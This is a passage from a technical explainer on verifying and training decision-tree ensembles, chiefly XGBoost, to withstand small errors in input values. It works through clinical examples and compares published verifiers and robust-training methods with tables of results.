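| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 × 8 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |

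On HIGGS, merging is about 3,000 times faster than the integer program, and the distance it certifies is 79% of the exact one. That percentage is rough because the integer program was so slow that it was run on only 50 records, compared with 500 for merging. On the two medical datasets, the integer program takes less than a tenth of a second, so merging saves almost no time. For models that small, a hospital can reasonably use the exact method, which also resolves the cases that merging would leave undecided.

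Letting the integer program's yes-or-no variables take fractional values also gives a bound without solving it exactly. On the diabetes model, this certified a distance of only 0.015 and took longer than merging. Training for robustness tightened the merging bound on both medical datasets, from 86% to 97% of the exact distance for diabetes, but loosened it on four of the other seven datasets.

### Budgets that are not boxes

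The argument that pairwise overlap is enough depends on the L∞ budget. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, extended the method to L1, L0 and other norms. For one tree, the gaps to a leaf's box stay the same, but the verifier adds them up for L1 and counts the non-zero ones for L0. The leaf for glucose above 126 and BMI above 30 is 5.4 away in L1 and 2 away in L0.

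For ensembles, Wang and colleagues also measure the distance from the record to the box that a combination of leaves shares, and discard the combination if that distance exceeds the budget. Suppose our patient has an L1 budget of 5.2. The leaf "glucose > 126" is 0.4 away and the leaf "BMI > 30" is 5 away, so the altered record can reach either of them, and their boxes overlap. But reaching both requires a change of 5.4, which is over the budget. With the graph alone, the verifier would still accept this combination, with a total of +0.6 − 0.5 + 0.3 = +0.4, and would fail to certify a patient who is in fact robust.

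The norm also changes how hard stumps are to verify. An L0 budget is easy, because the verifier can compute the most each feature could add to the total and pick the largest increases. For our patient, glucose can add 1.2 to the total of −1.4 and BMI can add 0.6, so the prediction flips only if both change. An L1 budget makes the problem NP-complete even for stumps. Crossing a threshold uses up budget equal to the distance to it and changes the score, so finding the best set of crossings within the budget is the knapsack problem. Wang and colleagues approximate it by dividing the budget into small steps and rounding in the direction that keeps the bound sound.

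They tested these methods on ensembles of 20 trees or 20 stumps trained to resist L∞ changes. For the trees, merging gave the same certified L1 error as the integer program on both medical datasets (8.0% for breast cancer and 33.1% for diabetes) and ran two to three times faster.

The L0 results were much worse. With an L0 budget of 1, the stumps' robust test error was 95.6% on breast cancer and 100% on diabetes. For every diabetes patient in the test set, the model either was already wrong or could be made wrong by changing one value. So training against small errors in every feature gave little or no protection against one large error.

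### Veritas: searching the worst cases first

Merging uses as much computation on combinations with very negative totals as on those that might flip the prediction. Devos, Meert and Davis (2021), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, avoid this by treating verification as an optimisation problem, searching for the record within the budget that has the highest total. If that total is negative, a "no diabetes" prediction is robust.

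Their tool, Veritas, builds up combinations one leaf at a time and keeps a list of the unfinished ones. Each unfinished combination s has an estimate

f(s) = g(s) + h(s).

Here g(s) is the sum of the scores of the leaves chosen so far. For each remaining tree, h(s) adds the highest score of any leaf that overlaps all the chosen ones. Veritas uses the A* search algorithm, always extending the combination with the highest f.

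For our patient, the search begins with no leaves chosen, so f is the tree-wise bound of +0.8. Veritas then tries both leaves of Tree 1.

- Glucose > 126: g = +0.6. Tree 2 can now give only −0.5 and Tree 3 only −0.3, so f = −0.2.
- Glucose ≤ 126: g = −0.6. Tree 2 can give +0.5 and Tree 3 gives −0.3, so f = −0.4.

The highest estimate is now −0.2, which already proves robustness. Continuing with "glucose > 126" leads to a complete combination with a total of exactly −0.2. The search can stop without exploring glucose values of 126 or below, because no total in that range can exceed −0.4.

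This works because h is admissible, meaning it never underestimates what the remaining trees can add, because it takes the best leaf of each tree separately, even if those leaves conflict. When a complete combination reaches the top of the list, no alternative has a better estimate, so the combination must be the true worst case. Silva bounds its boxes in much the same way. Veritas also orders the candidates by their estimates, which gives it a bound on the whole problem throughout the search.

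If time runs out, the highest f on the list is still a valid upper bound. Veritas can also give h less weight, which moves nearly finished combinations up the list so that the search quickly completes some of them. Each complete combination corresponds to real altered records, and its total is a lower bound on the worst case. If the upper bound is below zero, the prediction is proven robust. If the lower bound is above zero, the search has found a record that flips the prediction. If zero lies between the two bounds, robustness is still undecided, but more time can narrow the gap.

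Devos, Meert and Davis compared the three methods on seven datasets, none of them clinical. Four of their results follow, with each certified distance given as a share of the exact distance and each time given per record.

| Data | Merging, certified | Veritas, certified | Integer program | Merging | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 57% | 99% | 37 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| HIGGS | 46% | 88% | 44 min | 2.9 s | 1.5 s |
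| Web spam | 69% | 95% | 36 s | 1.2 s | 1.3 s |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 92% | 95% | 0.7 s | 0.07 s | 1.6 s |

Veritas gave the tighter average bound on all seven datasets and was faster than merging on four. Its worst-case running time is no better, since both methods may have to examine every combination. However, its running time is easier to control. On ten forest-cover records, merging took 0.43 seconds on average with two rounds and 11 seconds with three. With four rounds, it ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes. Veritas never used more than 150 megabytes in the experiments.

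The integer program also produces bounds as it runs, but they stay loose until just before the end. It took 114 hours over all the experiments, and stopping each run once its bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes. Veritas took 2.7 hours, and 82% of its answers were within 20% of the exact distance.

The integer program was exact and faster than Veritas on the digits 2 and 6. It took 0.7 seconds per record, compared with 23 in Chen and colleagues' tests of a model of the same size. The hardware and model tuning differed, but Devos, Meert and Davis also credit newer versions of the Gurobi solver. Speed-ups over integer programming reported in 2019 may therefore be out of date. However, the later *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, which two of Veritas's developers co-wrote, used Veritas to check tree ensembles that choose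 actions and found that it vastly outperformed Gurobi and the SMT solver Z3.

The same search can run over any region of possible records, without starting from a particular patient. Devos, Meert and Davis used it to find where a football model gave shots from outside the penalty area the highest chance of scoring, and some of the locations were next to the corner flag. The data contained only 11 shots from there, 8 of them goals, probably because the people labelling the matches recorded a kick from the corner as a shot only when it went in or forced a save. Clinical records could contain similar artefacts, and a search for extreme predictions is one way to find them.

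### Triage and other problems with several classes

A triage model might sort patients into "immediate", "urgent" and "routine". XGBoost builds one ensemble for each category and predicts the category whose ensemble has the highest total. A hospital may care more about whether an error can turn "immediate" into "routine" than about whether it can change the category at all. As the previous section showed, comparing categories two at a time can't always determine whether that specific change is possible.

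In 2024 Devos and colleagues extended Veritas to consider all the classes at once. The search maximises the target class's lead, which is its total score minus the highest total among the other classes. To estimate the lead for an unfinished combination of leaves, it adds up the highest reachable leaf scores for the target class and the lowest for each other class, then subtracts the largest of the other classes' sums from the target's. This estimate can overstate the lead but never understate it, so the search remains exact if it has enough time.

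In the previous section's example, class 0's lead is 15 − 18 = −3 in one record and 16 − 20 = −4 in the other, so the search correctly counts neither as a success. On a five-level triage scale, a hospital could run the search once for each level at least two below the patient's own, to prove that no error within the budget lowers the patient by two or more levels.

On seven benchmark datasets, these checks of a boosted ensemble took less than a second on average, though some took much longer. The models had only 5 to 20 trees per class because Devos and colleagues wanted every search to finish. For boosted trees, the joint search was usually slower than the pairwise shortcut because it considers the trees of every class at once.

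### Verifiers from 2025 and 2026

In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that Veritas is still the leading tool for robustness around a single record. Their tool, SViM, checks sensitivity to chosen features in ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, using an integer program based on the one by Kantchelian and colleagues. The original formulation was slower than an existing sensitivity verifier, but their improved version was about ten times faster than earlier methods. Sensitivity is a more complex problem than robustness because neither of the two records being compared is known in advance. Integer programs may therefore also be able to prove robustness for ensembles of this size, though SViM's results don't test that.

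Other general-purpose solvers are also improving. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares three kinds at finding the nearest record with a different prediction. If the search allows every possible change, the distance to that record is the exact robustness distance. Constraint programming, which works directly with the intervals between thresholds, was the most versatile across ten datasets. MaxSAT, which extends the logic solvers to optimisation, did best on ensembles in which each tree casts one vote, but boosted trees add scores instead. Integer programming remained competitive for models with a moderate number of thresholds when its set-up time could be spread over many records.

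SMT solvers are still used for mid-sized models. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies one to an XGBoost model of earthquake ground movement. The model has 100 trees of depth 5, with 2,380 leaves in total.

Exact verification still becomes exponentially slower as models grow. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) confirmed this with an integer program, which took 0.1 to 1,000 seconds to verify a test set, depending mostly on the dataset. Boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests. Among the boosted models, those trained for robustness took the longest.

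## Choosing splits in XGBoost that withstand shifted values

A verifier measures how robust a finished ensemble is but does not improve it. More proofs will succeed only if the training changes, and training a tree consists mostly of choosing thresholds.

### Training on attacked copies

The simplest defence adds altered copies of the training records, with their correct labels, and leaves the training algorithm unchanged. Kantchelian and colleagues did this for the digit model that their solver later could not handle. Before fitting each tree, they searched each of the 11,876 training images for the change of up to 28 pixels that would most worsen the current ensemble's prediction. They then fitted the tree to the originals and the altered copies together. Training took 1,000 rounds and used more than 11 million altered images.

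A limit of 28 pixels is an L0 budget, and this model was the hardest to fool under L0 of all the models tested. Its test error also fell slightly, from 0.25% to 0.20%. But under L1, L2 and L∞, much smaller changes were enough to fool it than to fool the original model.

In the example ensemble, correcting the prediction at one glucose value can weaken it at another. Without Tree 2, our patient scores −0.9 at the recorded glucose of 124 and +0.3 at 127. An attack would find that the prediction flips at 127, and the training set would gain a copy of the patient with a glucose of 127 and the label "no diabetes". A tree like Tree 2 corrects the prediction by lowering the score at 127 to −0.2. It also raises the score at 120 from −0.9 to −0.4, and the training set has no copy at 120 to limit that increase. If Tree 2 added 1.0 at 120 instead of 0.5, the patient would be misclassified there.

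Robust training should minimise the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause. An attack found by search causes a loss at most this high. Training on attacked copies therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but may not reduce the worst-case loss itself.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out a further difficulty specific to boosting. In each round, adversarial copies of the training examples are generated against the current ensemble, but only later trees can be trained on them. Earlier trees keep any weaknesses they had because they are never changed. In a neural network, training can adjust all the weights in response to each new attack.

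### Scoring a split by its worst assignment

Chen and colleagues, who also worked on the merging verifier, instead build robustness into the choice of every split. Any record within ε of a candidate threshold could end up on either side of it. They score each candidate split as if an adversary had placed those records to make the split least informative, and choose the one with the highest worst-case score.

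Suppose a node contains six patients, and glucose may be off by 5 mg/dL. The patients with readings of 100, 106 and 122 don't have diabetes, and those with 125, 128 and 140 do. XGBoost scores a split by

S = ½ [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ.

Here G and H are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the loss over the patients at the node, L and R mark the left and right groups, and λ and γ are penalties on complex trees. In the first tree, with the logistic loss and a starting score of zero, each patient without diabetes adds +0.5 to G, each patient with diabetes adds −0.5, and every patient adds 0.25 to H. With both penalties at zero, G²/H for a group is the difference between the numbers of patients with and without diabetes, squared and divided by the size of the group. A split at 123.5 puts the three patients with diabetes on one side and the three without on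 the other, so S = ½(9/3 + 9/3 − 0) = 3.

There are 2ⁿ ways to assign n ambiguous records to the left and right sides of a split, and finding the worst is NP-hard in general. Because XGBoost must score very many candidate splits, Chen and colleagues check only four assignments for each: every record left where it is, all the ambiguous records on the right, all of them on the left, and each of them switched to the opposite side. They use the lowest of the four scores as the robust score.

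| Threshold | Ambiguous readings | As recorded | All right | All left | Swapped | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 100, 106 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 114 | none | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 123.5 | 122, 125, 128 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 126.5 | 122, 125, 128 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 134 | none | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training picks 123.5, which separates the two groups perfectly. Swapping the three ambiguous patients leaves both sides half diabetic and half not, so the split's robust score is zero. Robust training picks 114, in the middle of a wide gap. That split always misclassifies the patient at 122, but no error of 5 mg/dL can change any of its six predictions. On these patients, the ordinary split has a test error of 0 and a robust test error of 3 in 6, while the robust split has 1 in 6 for both.

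The same scoring can change which feature the tree uses. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an example of ten points. A split on one feature classifies them with 80% accuracy, but small changes to their values could cause all ten to be misclassified. A split on the other feature is only 70% accurate, but it keeps that accuracy under any allowed change.

The four assignments may not include the worst one. Suppose the split is at 126.5 and the patient at 128 moves left, the one at 122 moves right and the one at 125 stays put. Both sides are then evenly mixed, so the true worst score is 0, not 0.33. This error doesn't change the choice of split here, since 114 still has the best score, but the robust score can be too optimistic and so gives no guarantee.

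For a single tree that uses a standard purity measure instead of XGBoost's score, the worst assignment comes as close as possible to putting the same share of each class on the left, because such a split carries no information. (The swap at 123.5 does exactly this, with two of the three patients from each class on the left.) *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) turns this into a formula that takes constant time per threshold. Its algorithm, GROOT, also tests the thresholds beyond which a patient is no longer ambiguous, so for a patient at 122 it tests 117 and 127 as well as 122. It accepts a separate budget for each feature and direction, which would suit a table where some values are more reliable than others. However, GROOT builds single trees and random forests, not boosted ensembles.

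### What robust splitting achieved

Chen and colleagues trained XGBoost models with and without robust splitting on eleven datasets. On the handwritten digits 2 and 6, the average L∞ distance to the nearest input that flips the prediction rose from 0.064 to 0.315 with robust splitting. Test error barely changed, although the robust trees were two levels deeper. The distance also grew on every other dataset, including two small medical ones, but test error often rose too. On cod-rna, a genetics dataset, the distance rose from 0.034 to 0.054 and test error rose from 3.5% to 12%. On the particle-physics data, test error rose from 24% to 29%.

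The cod-rna model was trained with ε = 0.2, nearly four times the average distance needed to flip its predictions, so a verifier still has to establish how much error the trained model withstands. An attack is a poor substitute for a verifier because it can miss closer flips. For the ordinary digit model, the attack that Chen and colleagues used on all their datasets found flips at an average distance of 0.168, while the integer program found them at 0.064. Only the attack's figures are available for the largest datasets, where the integer program timed out.

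According to the documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robusttrees* page, the group's modified version of XGBoost applies a single ε to every feature, so clinical features need a common scale first. Missing values are harder to handle. The robust version assumes there are none, because the distance between "missing" and a number has no clear meaning. The documentation suggests filling the gaps with zeros, which is natural for a blank pixel but misrepresents a missing potassium result.

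### Counting errors over the whole tree

Robust splitting considers one node at a time and places each ambiguous record on one side. In a finished tree, a record near several thresholds may be able to reach three or four leaves, and one wrong leaf among them is enough for an error. Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, prove that the purity-based criteria therefore minimise a lower bound on the worst-case squared loss. Training on attacked copies has the same weakness in a more severe form.

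Their own method counts errors directly. It tallies the wrong leaves that each training record can reach, and counts a record as an error if it can reach at least one. The algorithm splits a node only if doing so lowers the total number of errors. With our six patients, predicting "diabetes" for everyone gives three errors. Splitting at 123.5 also gives three, because the patients at 122, 125 and 128 can all cross the threshold, so the algorithm rejects that split. Splitting at 114 leaves one error, so the algorithm accepts that split. Updating the tallies is quick, so sorting the values takes most of the time, and training time grows only slightly faster than the number of records.

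Guo and colleagues combine these trees with AdaBoost, an older boosting algorithm in which each tree casts a weighted vote. They minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which they get by taking each tree's worst case separately, as Andriushchenko and Hein do. If every tree does better than random guessing under attack by at least some fixed margin, the robust error on the training data shrinks exponentially as trees are added.

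Across 18 datasets, the average robust test error was 21% for this method, 45% for Chen and colleagues' robust XGBoost and 91% for ordinary AdaBoost. The lack of a proven bound can't fully explain robust XGBoost's weak result, because GROOT's forests lack one too and averaged 25%. Tree depth may have contributed, since Guo and colleagues didn't limit it for robust XGBoost, whereas Chen and colleagues had used trees of at most eight levels.

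### Predicting a dose or a length of stay

A regression model predicts a number instead of a class, so robustness means that the prediction can't move too far. Suppose the worked ensemble predicted a length of stay of 5 days plus the total score. Our patient's prediction would be 3.6 days, and the three possible totals (−0.4, −1.4 and −0.2) would keep it between 3.6 and 4.8 days for any glucose error of up to 5 mg/dL. A ward planning its beds could probably tolerate a difference of 1.2 days. For a drug dose, an upward error may be much more dangerous than a downward one, so the verifier should report the highest and lowest possible predictions separately. The methods in the previous sections can do this because they already bound the total score.

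Training needs a worst-case loss instead of a worst-case class. If the patient actually stayed 4 days, the prediction's squared error is 0.16 with the recorded glucose value and 0.64 with the worst allowed value. Robust training should reduce the worst-case error.

*Learning Robust XGBoost Ensembles for Regression Tasks* (Sharma, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) derives an upper bound on this worst-case loss and uses it to choose XGBoost's splits. The bound has a closed-form formula, so computing it requires no search and takes constant time, about as long as checking four assignments. Checking four assignments can miss the worst case and give too low a score, whereas the true loss can never exceed the upper bound. The method works with any differentiable loss, including the logistic loss used for diagnoses, although the paper concentrates on regression.

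They tested the method on 19 regression datasets with a budget of 0.05. By their extended regression metrics, the ensembles were up to 44% more robust than the best existing method and up to 113% more robust than ordinary XGBoost. The typical gain was presumably smaller. In an interview for STAI CDT's *Atri Sharma Reaches Conference Milestone at UAI 2025* (2025), Sharma said that earlier methods were slow and often tied to particular tasks.

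In regression, "robust" can also mean less sensitive to outliers in the training data, such as a 4-day stay entered as 400 days. *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026) changes the loss function to reduce their influence. This can give a better model, but it doesn't limit how far a prediction moves when a new patient's glucose value is wrong.

### A comparison from 2025

The 2025 paper *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, by Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, covers the process from choosing ε to verifying the trained models. It uses six datasets, none of them clinical, with at most 10,000 records from each.

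Earlier work mostly set the attack budget ε by intuition or habit. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos train an ordinary random forest, guess a value for ε, and use the integer program to find which test predictions an attack within that budget can flip. They adjust ε until attacks flip about 10% of the correct predictions, which would lower a forest's accuracy from 90% to 81%. The resulting budgets range from 0.06 for German credit records to 0.00015 for card fraud.

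This makes the datasets comparable, but it would be a poor way for a hospital to choose its budget, because plausible errors depend on the meter and the laboratory, not on how easily a random forest fails. On a glucose scale running from 50 to 200 mg/dL, for example, 0.00015 of the range is about 0.02 mg/dL, far below any realistic error.

They repeated the search with forests of 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. Depth and tree count both contributed to the roughly exponential growth in verification time. On the larger or more complex datasets, deeper forests were vulnerable to smaller changes, while adding trees made little difference once there were enough of them. One could therefore estimate ε from a forest with a tenth of the trees, as long as its depth was close to the final model's. This made the search 10 to over 1,000 times faster.

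They then tuned and trained eight kinds of model, choosing settings that did well on both ordinary and robust accuracy. The table gives the median test error followed by the median robust test error, both in per cent, for four of these models.

| Data | Ordinary boosted trees | Robust XGBoost, Chen and colleagues | Robust boosting, Andriushchenko and Hein | GROOT forests, Vos and Verwer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
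| Wine | 7 / 16 | 5 / 13 | 6 / 17 | 3 / 14 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 15 / 20 | 9 / 20 | 8 / 10 | 6 / 8 |
| German credit | 31 / 34 | 27 / 30 | 27 / 28 | 30 / 31 |
| Adult (income) | 19 / 19 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 16 |
| Malware | 44 / 55 | 41 / 54 | 40 / 40 | 41 / 42 |
| Card fraud | 24 / 97 | 26 / 59 | 22 / 22 | 23 / 24 |

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos conclude that robust XGBoost did not improve robustness, and say they are unsure why. In their medians, though, its robust test error was lower than that of ordinary boosted trees on five datasets and the same on the sixth. On most of them, this was because it made fewer mistakes even without an attack. The gap between robust and ordinary test error, which reflects how many correct predictions an attack can flip, shrank clearly only on the card fraud data, and on the radar data it grew from 5 to 11 percentage points.

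This doesn't necessarily contradict the gains Chen and colleagues measured. They reported the average distance to a flip, which can grow a lot even if the few records closest to a threshold still flip under a small budget. The four-assignment shortcut may also be at fault. Either way, a hospital shouldn't assume that robust splitting has made its model robust.

Tuning ordinary forests and boosted trees with robustness in mind may be a simpler alternative to robust training. Tuned this way, they sometimes matched the robust methods, notably on the wine, credit and income data. Adding random noise to the training records could make a model less robust. On German credit, it cut a forest's test error from 27% to 22% but raised its robust test error from 30% to 50%.

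Robust XGBoost was at least quick to train, taking about 3 seconds on card fraud, compared with 47 minutes for Andriushchenko and Hein's method. The slowest algorithm, from *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019), was designed to minimise a loss under attack at each step. It took 48 minutes on the 351 radar records and couldn't finish on the three largest datasets within the two-day limit.

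Training and verification times were not correlated. Ordinary boosted trees were about ten times faster to verify than random forests. Robust XGBoost kept that advantage, while Andriushchenko and Hein's models lost part of it. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos suspect that boosting makes the integer program's search easier. But the tuned models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the experiment can't show whether boosting itself or these differences explain the advantage.

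Verification time also matters during training, because tuning for robustness means verifying every candidate model. GROOT's forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. Andriushchenko and Hein's models were about ten times faster to verify than to train, but in most cases this did not make up for their slow training.

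## Boosting that minimises a proven bound on the worst-case loss

Robust XGBoost checks only four assignments per split, so it can miss the worst one. Andriushchenko and Hein avoid this by fitting each new tree to minimise the exact worst-case loss for stumps, or an upper bound on that loss for deeper trees. Computing the bound takes one pass through the leaves.

### The exact worst case for stumps

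As before, y is +1 for patients with the disease and −1 for those without. The margin y·F(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and the worst-case margin is the lowest one that any allowed change can produce:

G(x) = min y·F(x + δ), over all changes δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

If G(x) is positive, the prediction is correct and no change within the budget can flip it.

Each stump tests a single feature. Grouping the stumps by feature therefore turns the total score into a sum of one-feature functions, F(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). Under an L∞ budget, each feature can move by up to ε whatever the others do, so one altered record can combine the worst glucose with the worst BMI. The minimum then splits up as well:

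G(x) = min y·g₁(x₁ + δ₁) + … + min y·g_d(x_d + δ_d).

Each term needs only a search along one line. The algorithm sorts the thresholds within reach and starts at the lowest value the feature can take. It then moves up past the thresholds one at a time, adding the change in score at each and recording the worst score so far.

For the patient with a glucose of 124, the search covers glucose values from 119 to 129:

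- At 119, Tree 1 gives −0.6 and Tree 2 gives +0.5, so glucose contributes −0.1.
- Above 121, Tree 2 drops by 1.0, and the contribution becomes −1.1.
- Above 126, Tree 1 rises by 1.2, and the contribution becomes +0.1.

The patient does not have diabetes, so the worst contribution is the highest one, +0.1. BMI has no threshold between 24 and 26, so it contributes −0.3 throughout that range. The worst total is +0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, as in the original three-row table, and the worst-case margin is +0.2.

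Searching each feature separately saves much more work when there are more features. If ten features each had ten intervals within reach, a full table would need ten billion rows, while the separate searches would cover a hundred intervals. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time for T stumps grows in proportion to T log T. On the test set of cod-rna, the genetics dataset from the previous section, Andriushchenko and Hein checked 271,617 records against 16 stumps in 0.07 seconds, whereas an integer program took six and a half minutes.

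The same routine finds the exact distance to the nearest flip. The worst total can change only at budgets where another threshold comes within reach, so we need to test only those budgets, in increasing order. For our patient they are 0.4, 0.6 and 5, and the worst total first turns positive at 5, the same distance the integer program found.

### The tree-wise bound for deeper trees

Deeper trees test several features along a path, so their sum no longer separates by feature. Andriushchenko and Hein replace the exact problem, which is NP-hard, with an easier one in which every tree may have its own altered record:

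min y·F(x + δ) ≥ min y·f₁(x + δ) + … + min y·f_T(x + δ).

The left-hand side applies a single change δ to all the trees, while the right-hand side, written G̃(x), uses the worst change for each tree separately. Choosing the changes separately can only lower the result, so G̃(x) never exceeds the true worst-case margin. If G̃(x) is positive, the record is certainly robust. Computing G̃(x) requires finding the worst reachable leaf of each tree, which takes time proportional to the total number of leaves.

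For our patient, the tree-wise bound on the total is again +0.8, so G̃ = −0.8. The true worst-case margin is +0.2, and the gap of 1.0 comes from the conflict between Trees 1 and 2.

Either of two changes to Tree 2 would close this gap. If its threshold were 110 instead of 121, the patient could reach only its −0.5 leaf, and the bound would equal the true worst total, −0.2. If its threshold stayed at 121 but its leaves were swapped, a glucose of 127 would be the worst value for both trees. The bound would still be +0.8, but the true worst total would now equal it.

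So the bound is loose only if a record can reach several leaves in at least two trees and no single change reaches the worst leaf of every tree. This becomes more likely with a wider budget, or with more trees that split on the same features. For an ordinary boosted model that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s, an integer program showed that 10.4% of the test images were correctly classified and robust, but the tree-wise bound certified none of them.

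### Scoring a split by its worst-case loss

The exponential loss exp(−y·F(x)) rises as the margin y·F(x) falls, so the worst-case loss is the loss at the worst-case margin, exp(−G(x)), and exp(−G̃(x)) is an upper bound on it. A record that G̃ fails to certify has G̃(x) ≤ 0, so its upper bound is at least 1. The sum of these upper bounds over the training set is therefore at least the number of training records that lack a proof.

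When a new tree f joins the ensemble, the bound for a record becomes

exp(−G̃(x)) · exp(−min y·f(x + δ)).

The first factor is a fixed weight. For our patient it is exp(0.8) = 2.2, compared with 0.25 in ordinary boosting, so when fitting the next tree, the algorithm weights the patient as one the model may get wrong.

Now suppose the new tree splits one feature at a threshold b, with a score of u at or below it and v above it. A record's contribution to the margin depends on its distance from b:

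- A record that cannot rise above b contributes y·u.
- A record that cannot fall to b or below contributes y·v.
- A record that can end up on either side contributes the smaller of y·u and y·v.

The third case becomes simple once we decide which leaf has the higher score. If it is the right one, an ambiguous patient with diabetes is worse off on the left, and an ambiguous patient without diabetes is worse off on the right. Each patient then counts on one definite side, and the best leaf values follow the usual formula for boosting with the exponential loss,

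u = ½ ln(W₊ / W₋),

where W₊ and W₋ are the total weights of the patients with and without diabetes who count on the left. The formula for v is the same for those on the right. The algorithm also tries the opposite order, with the left leaf higher, and keeps whichever gives the lower loss. If the formula contradicts the assumed order, the best values within that order are equal, and the split does nothing.

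For example, of the six patients from the previous section, those with glucose readings of 100, 106 and 122 do not have diabetes, and those with 125, 128 and 140 do. Each reading may be off by up to 5 mg/dL. Before the first tree, each patient has a weight of 1 and the total loss is 6.

| Threshold | Count on the left | Count on the right | u | v | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | none | all six | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
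| 114 | 100, 106 | 122, 125, 128, 140 | −1 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| 123.5 | 100, 106, 125, 128 | 122, 140 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 126.5 | 100, 106, 125, 128 | 122, 140 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 134 | 100, 106, 122, 125, 128 | 140 | −0.20 | 1 | 5.3 |

The split at 123.5, which ordinary training selects, doesn't lower the worst-case loss. Neither does the one at 126.5, which scored slightly above zero in the four-assignment check. With only one tree, the bound equals the exact worst-case loss.

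At 114, neither patient on the left has diabetes, so the formula would make u infinitely negative. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore keep every leaf value roughly between −1 and +1, and found that this limit also worked well against overfitting.

### Finding the best threshold and leaf values

A record starts or stops being ambiguous only when the threshold crosses x − ε or x + ε. For n training records, the algorithm therefore needs to try only 2n thresholds per feature, one just outside each end of each record's range. If several neighbouring thresholds tie for the lowest loss, the algorithm takes the middle of their interval.

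For the six patients, the loss is lowest at every threshold between 111 and 120, so the algorithm splits at the midpoint, 115.5. With a threshold above 117, the patient at 122 could cross to the correct side, but the loss doesn't change because that patient is still on the wrong side in the worst case. At 120, the patient at 125 also becomes ambiguous, and the loss rises.

For any fixed threshold, the loss is a convex function of u and v, so any local minimum that a numerical search finds is also a global minimum. To see why the loss is convex, note that y·u and y·v are both linear, and the smaller of two linear functions is concave. Applying a decreasing convex loss to a concave function gives a convex function, and the sum of these functions over all records is also convex.

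The argument covers the logistic loss as well as the exponential loss, although the leaf values then have no closed form and the algorithm has to find them numerically. Andriushchenko and Hein avoid the quadratic approximation of the loss that XGBoost uses to score splits, because an approximation could fall below the true loss and the result would no longer be a bound.

### Pruning so that every tree lowers the bound

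The algorithm grows a deeper tree in the usual greedy way, one split at a time. At each node it considers every record that could reach that node after an allowed change, so the same patient can appear in several branches.

A split that reduces the loss at its own node can still raise the bound for the whole tree. Suppose a patient without diabetes can reach both branches of a tree, and the worst leaf on the right scores +0.6. A new split on the left lowers the patient's score there from −0.2 to −0.5. This reduces the patient's loss at that node, but the patient's worst leaf is still the one on the right, so the bound for this patient stays the same. If the split also increases another patient's worst-case loss, the bound for the whole tree goes up.

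Andriushchenko and Hein correct this after growing the tree. Starting from the leaves, they remove splits wherever this is needed to bring down the bound computed over the whole tree. In the extreme case, only the split at the root is left. A single split has no other branches to interfere with it, so minimising its loss minimises the bound directly. Every tree they add therefore lowers the bound on the training set. (If no split could lower it, there would be nothing left for boosting to do.)

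Boosting libraries usually multiply each new tree by a learning rate α between 0 and 1, to avoid overfitting. The guarantee survives this, again because of convexity. If B(0) is the bound without the new tree and B(1) the bound with all of it, then

B(α) ≤ (1 − α)·B(0) + α·B(1),

which is below B(0) whenever B(1) is.

None of this guarantees that the error on new patients will fall, so Andriushchenko and Hein hold back a fifth of the training records and use them to decide how many trees to keep.

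### What the guarantee costs

XGBoost sorts a feature's values and then goes through them once, updating running totals, which takes time proportional to n log n. The robust method tries up to 2n thresholds and goes through up to n records for each, so its time grows with n². For the 169,807 patients in the Taiwanese deterioration study, n² is about 10,000 times as large as n log n. Andriushchenko and Hein consider the extra time relatively small for solving a harder problem, but it is substantial for a hospital with a large database, and it is consistent with the slow training times in the 2025 comparison.

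Some of this computation looks avoidable. Once we fix which leaf is higher, each record changes sides only once as the threshold moves up, so running totals should be enough for the exponential loss here too. Guo and colleagues reached n log n with a different method, for trees built on error counts.

The bound also makes the finished model faster to certify. For 88 trees trained on the digits 2 and 6, it certified the whole test set of 1,990 images in 0.1 seconds, compared with 2.6 minutes for an integer program. The integer program was already a fast version that only checked whether a change within the budget could flip the prediction, without finding the smallest such change. For a model covering all ten digits, the bound took 4.6 seconds and the integer program took five and a half days. A hospital that tries many settings could therefore recover part of the extra training time.

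### Why the bound becomes tight after training

Training on the bound can work even though it certified none of the robust images for an ordinary model, because training favours ensembles for which the bound is accurate.

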